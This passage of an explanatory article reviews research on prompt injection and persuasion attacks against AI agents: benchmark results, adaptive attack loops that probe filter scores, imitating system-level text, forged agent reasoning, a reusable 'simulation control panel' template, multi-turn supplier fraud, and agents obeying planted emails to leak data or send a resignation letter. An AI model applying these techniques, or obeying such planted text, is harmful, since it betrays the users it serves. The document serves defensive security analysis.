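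The 16-point average is weak evidence about requests that models always refuse, because the researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. All three models were also smaller than their developers' flagships. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from getting the model to answer a milder chemistry question first. In the published example, the control conversation had no earlier question, so the increase may have come from the model continuing in the style of its previous answer. That would still help an attacker, but it wouldn't require anything like a person's wish to be consistent.

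Meincke and colleagues do not know exactly why persuasion works. They think that models learn from human writing how people respond to experts, friends and favours, and that later training, which rewards cooperative answers, reinforces this. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro describe an observation that fits this explanation. Models were more likely to do something if a prompt cited a survey of people in favour of it, but a survey of AIs had no effect.

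The researchers also said that compliance drops sharply when a newer model detects a persuasion tactic. To put such models under time pressure, they had to hide a countdown to a reboot in a long list of dull details. When models resist obvious persuasion, attackers turn to subtler wording, which is also harder for a filter to detect.

### Deception by a third party

In a jailbreak, the user usually has to ask for the forbidden thing in some form, so a filter can look for that request despite the persuasion around it. The request in the restructuring email wasn't forbidden in itself, since HR assistants look up addresses all the time. The harm depended on who was asking and where the data went.

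A user is entitled to make requests, so the model has to decide which ones to grant, but the sender of an email has no authority over the recipient's agent. The agent should give the sender's instructions no weight, however persuasive. Jailbreak results therefore cannot show how often deception by outsiders succeeds.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested persuasion on web agents using copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They gave the agents 18 everyday tasks and planted text where an outsider could write, such as in a calendar entry or a profile. Each text combined one of seven persuasion principles with one of five known methods of manipulating LLMs, and urged the agent to click a link to an attacker's site. Six models from 2025 clicked in 25% of 3,780 runs. GPT-5 had the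 lowest rate, 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 43%. A click gives the attacker control over what the agent reads next, but no data has leaked at that point.

Every planted text used some form of persuasion, so the experiment cannot show what persuasion adds, but it does allow comparisons between techniques. Appeals to what other people do worked in 32% of their 540 runs, and appeals to shared identity in 18%. Among the manipulation methods, open commands to override earlier instructions worked least often, in 15% of 756 runs, compared with 31% for the best method. This fits OpenAI's account of blunt commands losing their effect.

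The design of the page made an even bigger difference. In a controlled comparison on one email task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked 46% of the time when the text came with a button and 6% when it came with an ordinary link. A filter that checks only the wording would miss this difference.

For two of the tasks, Korgul and colleagues also changed up to a fifth of the planted text so that it referred to what the user wanted, for example "the event details" instead of "the content". The attacks' average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on one task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the other. The researchers warn against generalising from such a small sample. But if the effect is real, the changes that make an attack more effective also make it harder to filter, because the planted text looks more like the rest of the page.

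### Manipulation over several turns

An attacker can also spread the deception over several messages. Suppose an assistant handles a company's invoices. An attacker posing as a supplier asks which invoices are outstanding, and the assistant answers. The attacker then says they will soon change banks and asks for help keeping the records up to date, and the assistant agrees. In a final message, the attacker gives the new account number and refers to this agreement.

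Genuine suppliers send messages like these. A filter that scores one message at a time rates all three as ordinary, because the change from helping with records to redirecting payments happens between messages. A filter that reads the whole conversation might detect that the requests are growing, but the conversation would look the same if the supplier really had changed banks.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested one step of this kind with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The model acted as an assistant preparing a factual brief, which the user had not given it permission to release. Another AI agent, posing as a helpful service, first got the assistant to agree to prepare the brief and have the evidence reviewed. It later proposed releasing the brief outside the organisation, and in half of the conversations it cited the earlier agreement to justify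 this.

The history, the proposal and the user's permissions were the same with and without the reminder, but the assistant made an unauthorised request for release in 58 of 60 conversations with it, compared with 26 of 60 without it. The assistant's final assessment of the facts was correct every time, so a filter that checked the brief for errors would have found none.

In one of Boots's control conditions, the assistant made an unauthorised request in all 60 conversations without any earlier agreement. This complicates the idea that small agreements gradually wear down resistance. The agreement used in other conversations included limits, such as marking claims as verified only with evidence, and perhaps these made the assistant more careful. If so, the attacker's reminder mostly removed a protection that the agreement had created. Boots cautions that this control condition cannot isolate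 the effect of the reminder.

The assistant's input always included a record of what the user had authorised. This record would have exposed the request, but the assistant often failed to act on it. In a separate test with 80 attacks per condition, Boots gave the assistant instructions to check evidence and permissions, along with the results of a trusted evidence check. Violations fell from 47.5% to 15%. Showing the assistant only where each report came from raised violations to 76%. The tested model, Qwen3-4B, is much smaller than the models in most commercial agents, so the exact rates may not carry over.

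### Is prompt injection like a scam?

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams and social engineering. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI likens an agent to a customer-service employee who will inevitably be misled by some customers and therefore needs limits on what they can give away.

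The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. Companies can teach people to recognise scams, but only the developer can fix the model. The Decoder says the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

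Outside experts quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) also blame the technology. Like David C, one of them points to the missing boundary between data and instructions.

If engineers restored this boundary and built a model that never obeyed commands in emails, the restructuring email could no longer make the agent send out an address. The false supplier could still succeed, because the user did ask the assistant to pay invoices, and the new account number is data rather than a command. Like a human bookkeeper, the assistant has to accept some of what it reads as true to do this job. OpenAI's comparison therefore fits this kind of deception, and the kind of technical fix The Decoder wants would not be enough to prevent it.

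The comparison is much weaker when an attack needs no believable story. In a demonstration from OpenAI's December post, the user asks the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds an attacker's email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, and sends it. Hardly any employee would follow such an email. A reliable boundary between instructions and data would prevent this attack, so The Decoder is right to treat it as a flaw in the technology. OpenAI says an updated version of the agent detects the attack, but detection doesn't provide that boundary.

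The Decoder's point about training is less convincing, since developers can also train models to resist manipulation, as OpenAI does. Its concern about responsibility is more persuasive. Radware notes that the victim of ShadowLeak never had to open the email, and that the attacker could hide the instructions from human readers. Teaching people to spot suspicious emails does not help when only the agent reads them, though users can reduce the risk by following OpenAI's advice to give agents narrow tasks and review confirmation requests carefully.

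Fraud against people is also harder to repeat than fraud against models. A con artist who fools one bookkeeper has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious. Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, and different models often share some too. Korgul and colleagues found that injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. An attacker can therefore develop a message against one model in private, then send it to people who use another.

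## How do adaptive attackers defeat fixed defences?

Adaptive attackers defeat fixed defences by trial and error. Because the defence doesn't change, whatever an attacker learns from one failed attempt still applies to the next.

Radware's researchers developed the restructuring email in this way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published jailbreak and prompt injection defences in the same way. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their paper appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference.

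### The advantage of moving second

Developers choose a defence before they know which attacks it will face. The attacker chooses afterwards and needs only one attack that works. Suppose a filter always stops 99 of 100 kinds of attack and never stops the last kind. If a test uses each kind equally often, 1% of attempts succeed. But an attacker who tries the kinds in random order finds the one that works after about 50 attempts on average, and then succeeds every time by using only that kind.

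Attackers defeat a defence sooner if they know how it works, and security engineers usually assume that they do. This convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military cryptography. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An owner can replace a leaked key quickly but may need years to replace a leaked design. Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to LLM defences. They also give the attacker plenty of computing power, so that a good result reflects the defence's strength rather than the attacker's lack of resources.

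Nasr and colleagues point to a precedent in image recognition. More than a decade ago, researchers found that slight changes to an image's pixels could make a classifier mislabel it. Others published defences, often at leading conferences, and variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini, one of Nasr's co-authors, and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered images. Researchers in that field learned to distrust a defence until somebody had attacked it with its design in mind. Nasr and colleagues complain that LLM researchers have overlooked this lesson. Many test a new defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack without adjusting it to the defence.

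Attacks on language models are harder to automate than attacks on image classifiers. A pixel's brightness can change by tiny steps, so software can calculate which small change will mislead a classifier most. Algorithms that did this needed little computation and broke image defences far better than people could. Text has no such tiny steps, and a small edit can have a large and unpredictable effect on a model. GCG, the best-known attempt to apply the method to text, can send a model 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens. Skilled people often did better by hand, so Nasr and colleagues used both software and people.

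### Propose, score, select, update

Most adaptive attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising and updates the method for generating more. The loop ends when a candidate works or the attacker's budget runs out.

An attacker who can see a filter's score can work out which words raise it most. The simple word-count filter from the section on filters gave a text containing "ignore" and "instructions" a score of 0.62, above its threshold of 0.5. Removing "instructions" lowers the score to 0.27, while removing "ignore" instead lowers it to 0.18, so the attacker learns that "ignore" has the greater weight without seeing the weights. A filter that returned only "blocked" or "allowed" would reveal less. The edited text must also still work on the main model, so attackers usually score its effect on both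 the filter and the model.

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, which differ mainly in how they produce new candidate texts. Gradient methods such as GCG calculate promising token changes from the model's internal values, so they need access to those values. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking LLM by rewarding it for high-scoring texts. Search methods have an LLM rewrite earlier candidates and keep the best of them. In human red-teaming, people do all four steps themselves.

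Automated attackers can also exploit a badly chosen score. In one experiment, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, although this gave no information about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Results for the 12 defences

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday office tasks and encounters text planted to divert it. They selected 80 scenarios and allowed the automated search up to 800 queries in each. The table shows the share of scenarios in which an attack worked. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo.

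| Kind of defence | Defence | Main model | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt wording | Prompt Sandwiching | MetaSecAlign 70B | 4% | 99% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | MetaSecAlign 70B | 2% (developers' figure) | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% |
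| Filter | Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The researchers attacked the other four defences with reinforcement learning on different benchmarks. The attacks had success rates of 98% against RPO, which adds optimised wording to the prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method. They also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, another training method, and Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret.

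Spotlighting's 1% result is due in large part to the main model, whose developers had already trained it to resist injections. Spotlighting barely protected Gemini 2.5 Pro against either attack. The static attack worked in 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 30% without it, and the adaptive attack worked in 99% with it and 100% without it.

GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack in every scenario, with or without a defence, so a tester who used only that attack would have found no weakness. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence. Spotlighting and PIGuard seem to have helped here, but the search still succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard.

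PIGuard resisted the search better than the other filters, but an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a filter. The agent also completed 39% with Protect AI's filter, which stopped far fewer attacks.

### Why each kind of defence failed

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both rest on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. Many successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Reminding the model of the user's task does little to stop these attacks, and may even give it a reason to take the extra step.

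Models with training defences had been taught to resist attacks prepared in advance. In most attempts, the attacking model got past these defences by imitating system-level text, a style the training had evidently not covered well enough. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer who is speaking largely from style. Earlier work on image classifiers had shown that training on a fixed set of attacks does not protect against new ones, but that generating new attacks throughout training gave meaningful protection.

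Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like routine company procedures. The filters could not have blocked them without flagging harmless text far more often. The restructuring email posed the same problem. The search had to find a single text that both evaded the filter and worked against the main model, and it usually did. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

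The secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly does not know. MELON runs the agent twice on the same material, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise it. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material probably caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injection.

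Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defence to use secrets, as long as the attacker cannot work around them. Against MELON, the search sometimes found texts that caused the harmful action only in the first run, even though it had no information about the second. When the attacker knew the design and could aim for this from the start, the success rate rose from 76% to 95%. Against Data Sentinel, successful texts redefined the user's task while the model kept repeating the secret word.

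*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that all four kinds of defence fail for the same reason. They judge whether incoming text looks or behaves like an injection, but the attacker writes that text and can change whatever the defence examines while keeping the same goal. The paper proposes checking whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker does not control.

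Such a check should stop an agent from emailing a stranger when the user asked only for a list of meetings. It would be less useful against the false supplier in the previous section, because paying an invoice follows from a request to pay invoices.

### People and automated search

For the human part of the study, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote planted text for 40 challenges and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed each submission. They did not know which defence, if any, was in use. They beat every challenge and made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

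In the 29 scenarios common to the contest and the automated search, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. A very good human attacker can therefore still outperform the automated search, but the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario largely because there were so many of them.

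The contest also produced success rates per submission, which are closer to the p in the formula for residual risk. In one challenge, participants attacked an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode. Without MELON, 11.1% of submissions worked, and with it 0.4% did. An attacker would need about 9 submissions on average in the first case and 250 in the second, so MELON made this attack nearly 28 times as laborious. But if each submission has an independent 0.4% chance, the probability that at least one of 500 works is

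1 − (1 − 0.004)^500 ≈ 87%

A defence can greatly reduce the success rate per attempt and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. The contest's rates for individual challenges are rough, since participants varied in skill and not all tried every challenge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate in one scenario rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when Spotlighting was on. The increase is probably due more to who took part than to any harm done by the markers.

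### Does adapting help, or just trying more often?

The static attack had one text per scenario and the adaptive search had up to 800, so the gap between their results could come partly from the number of tries. Other experiments help separate the effect of more tries from the effect of adaptation.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark listed by the ICML 2026 conference, tested how an attacker's memory affects its success. In three scenarios, an attacking LLM had up to 15 attempts against another model. It succeeded in 13 of 36 trials when it could see its earlier attempts and the target's responses, but in none of 36 when it had the same number of attempts without that history. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested only three scenarios, which they had selected themselves.

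The full benchmark has 21 scenarios and used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, in 945 trials. The researchers scored the same trials twice, once on the first attempt alone and once on up to 15 attempts:

| Defending model | Success on first attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

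The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so a longer test would probably have found more weaknesses. These averages also combine scenarios with very different results. In a follow-up with 60 trials per model, attackers got Opus to reveal a password in 38 trials and GPT-5.4 in 14. When attackers used a forged claim of authority to get a paper accepted, the attack worked 47 times on Gemini and never on Opus. An adaptive attacker can look for the weakness of whichever model a company uses.

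In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small models. They tailored attacks to each defence, and these succeeded in more than half of the test cases against every one. To separate the effect of adaptation from that of optimisation in general, they also attacked two of the defences with strings that software had optimised without taking the defence into account.

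One defence was a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as the gibberish GCG tends to produce. With the Vicuna-7B agent, ordinary optimised strings succeeded against this filter in 24% of cases, while strings tailored to it succeeded in 76%. The other defence paraphrases incoming text to disrupt such strings. With the Llama3-8B agent, tailoring the strings raised the success rate against this defence from 8% to 54%.

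Tailoring the attacks also made them much harder to detect. A trained detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the tailored attacks on one agent and 10% of those on the other. A company relying on the 61% figure would have greatly overestimated the detector's protection against tailored attacks.

Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker complete access to the models and defences, and tested each defence separately. They suggest that several detectors together might do better. But Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters. Individual detectors failed against adaptive attacks in both studies, so adding more detectors of the same kind may not help much.

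He et al. compared static and adaptive attacks on more recent small models, using the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

He et al. measured the success rate of static attacks on 420 cases, but that of adaptive attacks on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset". If those 40 cases were easier to attack, they account for part of the gap. The 20-point difference on Qwen3-4B is therefore not a reliable measure of how much adaptation adds, though its direction agrees with the other studies. He et al. also report that their defence keeps the success rate of every adaptive attack they tried below 10%. Attackers who have studied that defence may do better, as they did with earlier defences.

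### Reusing a successful attack

When an attacker develops a message in private, the company whose users receive it sees none of the failed attempts.

To test how well attacks could be reused, Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful input sequences three times each against each of the three models. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the original target and 12% against the other two models. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

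Korgul and colleagues found much more transfer of attacks from GPT-5 to other models. The two results may still be compatible, because GPT-5 was the most resistant model in their study, and an attack that defeats a strong model often works on a weaker one, while the reverse is less likely.

### How realistic are these attackers?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately made assumptions that favoured the attacker. They allowed large computing resources because they wanted to test whether a defence could be broken, not measure how hard it was to break. In the tests on filters, the attacker's search also received the filter's confidence score, which a commercial product might not reveal. *PIArena* (2026), which presents a platform for testing prompt injection, reports that the study lacks the technical detail and code others would need to reproduce it.

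Many attacks took little effort, which weakens the objection about computing power. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. These medians exclude the scenarios in which the search failed. The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, so most of the 800 were unnecessary.

Detailed feedback is a bigger advantage, though a determined attacker can often get some. Anybody can download three of the four filters and run them privately. An attacker targeting a commercial assistant's users can open an account and see how it handles a planted email. An attacker that knew nothing about MELON's design defeated it in 76% of scenarios. But the contest participants could watch the agent's reasoning, while many real attackers would have to guess why an attempt failed.

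Automated attacks also do worse on some recent models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested them on agents without added defences, using 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks. The best search method succeeded in 45.2% of trials on Qwen3-4B but only 4.7% on GPT-5. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details instead of carrying out the planted instruction, which stopped the attack.

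Gradient methods did worse still. Strings optimised on Qwen3-4B worked in fewer than 2% of trials on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even when the target was Qwen itself, on part of the benchmark choosing replacement tokens at random did about as well as using the gradients. Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient attacks on LLMs unreliable. A defence tested only against GCG has therefore not been tested against a strong attack.

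The 4.7% success rate does not make GPT-5 safe from a persistent attacker. When Hofer and colleagues repeated the search four times and tried each resulting text six times, at least one trial succeeded for 30% of the task pairs, even though each search had at most five rounds of revision. Switching to a stronger attacking model, from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5, raised the success rate of reusable attacks on GPT-5 from 0.4% to 4.7%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) also finds that stronger attacking models still succeed against newer targets that static attacks no longer affect.

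The attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 looked like ordinary document content or a necessary step in the user's task, while open attempts to override its instructions mostly failed. This fits the shift towards social engineering that OpenAI reports.

Some fixed defences stop adaptive attacks in particular cases. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt telling the model to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, this reduced successful adaptive attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the two scenarios that relied on false authority, successful attacks fell from 23 out of 90 to none, but the added paragraph had no effect on the theft of a password.

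All of these experiments also kept the defence's design unchanged while the attacker learned. A real provider can look for repeated failed attacks, close the account behind them and retrain its filter. Jain and colleagues tested a small step in this direction. They let the defending model remember the attacker's earlier attempts, and the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. An attacker could avoid this by starting a new conversation each time, unless the provider links the attempts through other information, such as account or payment details.

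## How well do current models resist a persistent attacker?

The most resistant models now withstand more than 99% of single prompt injection attempts in some tests, but persistent attackers still succeed in some scenarios. How often they succeed depends heavily on their skill. In a Google DeepMind study, three attacking models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in every scenario, with 150 queries for each. A stronger attacking model succeeded in 13% of the scenarios, and in 34% with about twice as many queries.

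### What repeated attempts add

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula can be checked against published results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred.

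The predictions are too high because the formula gives every scenario the same p. Some scenarios are easier to attack than others, and an attacker succeeds in many of the easy ones within the first few attempts. The scenarios that remain are mostly hard, so later attempts achieve less than the average suggests. Two invented mixtures of easy and hard scenarios come much closer to the reported figures:

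| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% in every scenario | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 7.5% in 63% of scenarios, 0% in the rest | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 7.9% in 59% of scenarios, 0.1% in the rest | 4.7% | 33.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| Reported for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | not measured |

Both mixtures fit, but one levels off at 63% and the other reaches 85% after 1,000 attempts. A test that stops at 100 attempts cannot show which would happen.

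The formula also overestimates an attacker's chance of success when the attempts are similar. If one wording fails in a scenario, a slight variation on it will probably fail too, so ten variations are less likely to produce a success than ten independent attempts. Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect, making the formula underestimate the attacker's chance.

Even if some scenarios are easier to attack than others, the expected loss, R, stays the same as long as attackers spread their attempts evenly. About 470 of 10,000 attempts succeed under each of the three assumptions in the table. But attackers who find a weak scenario can send all their later attempts there, and the average rate then underestimates how often they succeed.

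### What the Opus 4.5 benchmark measured

Anthropic describes the benchmark in the system card, or safety test report, for Opus 4.5. The attacks came from a public competition, and Gray Swan selected the ones that had worked on several models. The attacks are static, and Anthropic expects determined attackers with enough time to have more success.

The system card gives success rates for indirect injections alone, and higher rates for a set that also includes direct injections and jailbreaks. The Decoder describes its figures only as prompt injection results, so they may come from either set.

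*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) attributes the same three figures to a different test, in which an adaptive attacker called Shade targets coding agents. This appears to be a mistake. In Anthropic's results for coding agents, Shade's success rate against Opus 4.5 is 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200 with extended thinking (reasoning before acting), and 0.7% and 17.5% without it. A company that relied on the paper's attribution would think its coding agent far weaker than Anthropic found it to be.

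### Results for newer models

Anthropic had stopped using this benchmark by July 2026, when it published its system card for Claude Opus 5, because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. It switched to a newer benchmark that Gray Swan built with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 indirect injections, again selected because they worked on several models.

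| Model | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable version of GPT-5.6, and the other two did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns that its result is not directly comparable with the other models' results, because the attacks came from a competition whose participants had targeted Gemini 3.1 Pro.

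Anthropic ran these tests on its own model and its competitors', so independent confirmation would be valuable. It tested Claude without additional safeguards but used the other models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. Any effect of this difference would favour the competitors.

For the email assistant in the first section, 50,000 attempts at a 0.2% success rate would produce 100 successes and a loss of £200,000. A 3.1% rate would produce 1,550 successes and a loss of £3.1 million. Both estimates are probably too high, because they assume every attempt is as effective as the attacks selected for the benchmark.

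Anthropic also reports tests in which the attacker makes many attempts at each scenario. Shade attacks agents that write code and agents that use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It combines automated search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human attackers. For agents that browse the web, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers. The table shows in how many scenarios at least one attempt succeeded, with extended thinking on and additional safeguards off:

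| Model | Coding (200 attempts each) | Computer use (200 attempts each) | Web browsing (10 attempts each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |

Mythos 5 resisted attacks well in coding but badly in web browsing, so an owner needs test results for the kind of agent they plan to use.

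The computer-use test is also an extreme example of unequal difficulty. About 15 of Shade's 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If every scenario had a success rate of 0.54% per attempt, the formula would predict at least one success in 66% of scenarios after 200 attempts, but the actual figure was 7%.

Safeguards outside the model further reduced the number of scenarios in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic uses probes that check each tool's results before the model acts on them. With these probes on, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 4 coding scenarios, down from 13. For Mythos 5 the number rose from 8 to 11, although the share of successful attempts fell slightly, so differences of a few scenarios may be due to chance. In the browsing test, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks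 dangerous actions, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 scenarios. At 95% confidence, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%.

A newer model does not always do better than its predecessor. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted all of Shade's attempts in computer use. For its successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. Anthropic had promised to develop stronger attacks after Opus 4.5's result, so the later test may have been harder.

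Like the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, Anthropic's adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, since Shade can practise on the test scenarios themselves.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan's benchmarks come from competitions in which members of the public attack AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition that covered agents built on 22 models. Participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attacks, and over 60,000 of them, about one in 30, got an agent to violate its policies. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives a similar rate of one violation every 25 chats.

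Zou and colleagues used the competition data to build the benchmark on which Anthropic later tested Opus 4.5. When they published it, the attack success rate was close to 100% for all the agents and policies they tested. This is consistent with the competition's rate of one success in 30 attempts, because most of those attempts were experiments that failed. Opus 4.5's rate of 63% after 100 attempts was an improvement on the earlier benchmark results. The researchers found hardly any relationship between an agent's resistance and its model's size, general capability or computing budget.

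*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox, trying to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Few real attackers know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the participants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But the assistant acted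 only once after reading the injected text, so participants could not build up an attack over several turns.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once in all 37 scenarios against Gemini and in 13 of 37 against Opus, not counting four pilot scenarios. The organisers had asked providers to switch off their filters, so these figures describe the models without them. Most models, including Opus, also ran without extended thinking.

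Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, emphasises that successful attacks kept coming at a roughly constant rate. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but a participant who found a working attack could change a few words and succeed again in the same scenario. The number of successes can therefore keep growing while the number of vulnerable scenarios stays the same, so the constant rate does not mean that every scenario would eventually be broken.

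Dziemian also argues that even 0.5% is serious, because an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day. But the rate applies only to texts that contain an attack. At that rate, an agent that reads 5,000 emails a day, one of them malicious, would face about two successful attacks a year, not 25 a day.

One attack template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. The researchers classified the attempts into 27 strategies. Forged reasoning, written to look like the agent's own thoughts, had the highest success rate at 4.3%, and emotional manipulation had the lowest at 1.6%. Attempts used about four strategies on average, so these rates do not isolate the effect of any single strategy.

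The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model to see how well they transferred. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, but none of those developed on Qwen3 VL, a weak model, worked on Opus. Jain and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Attacks that defeat the strongest model are therefore the most useful to steal or buy.

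### Hiding an attack from the user

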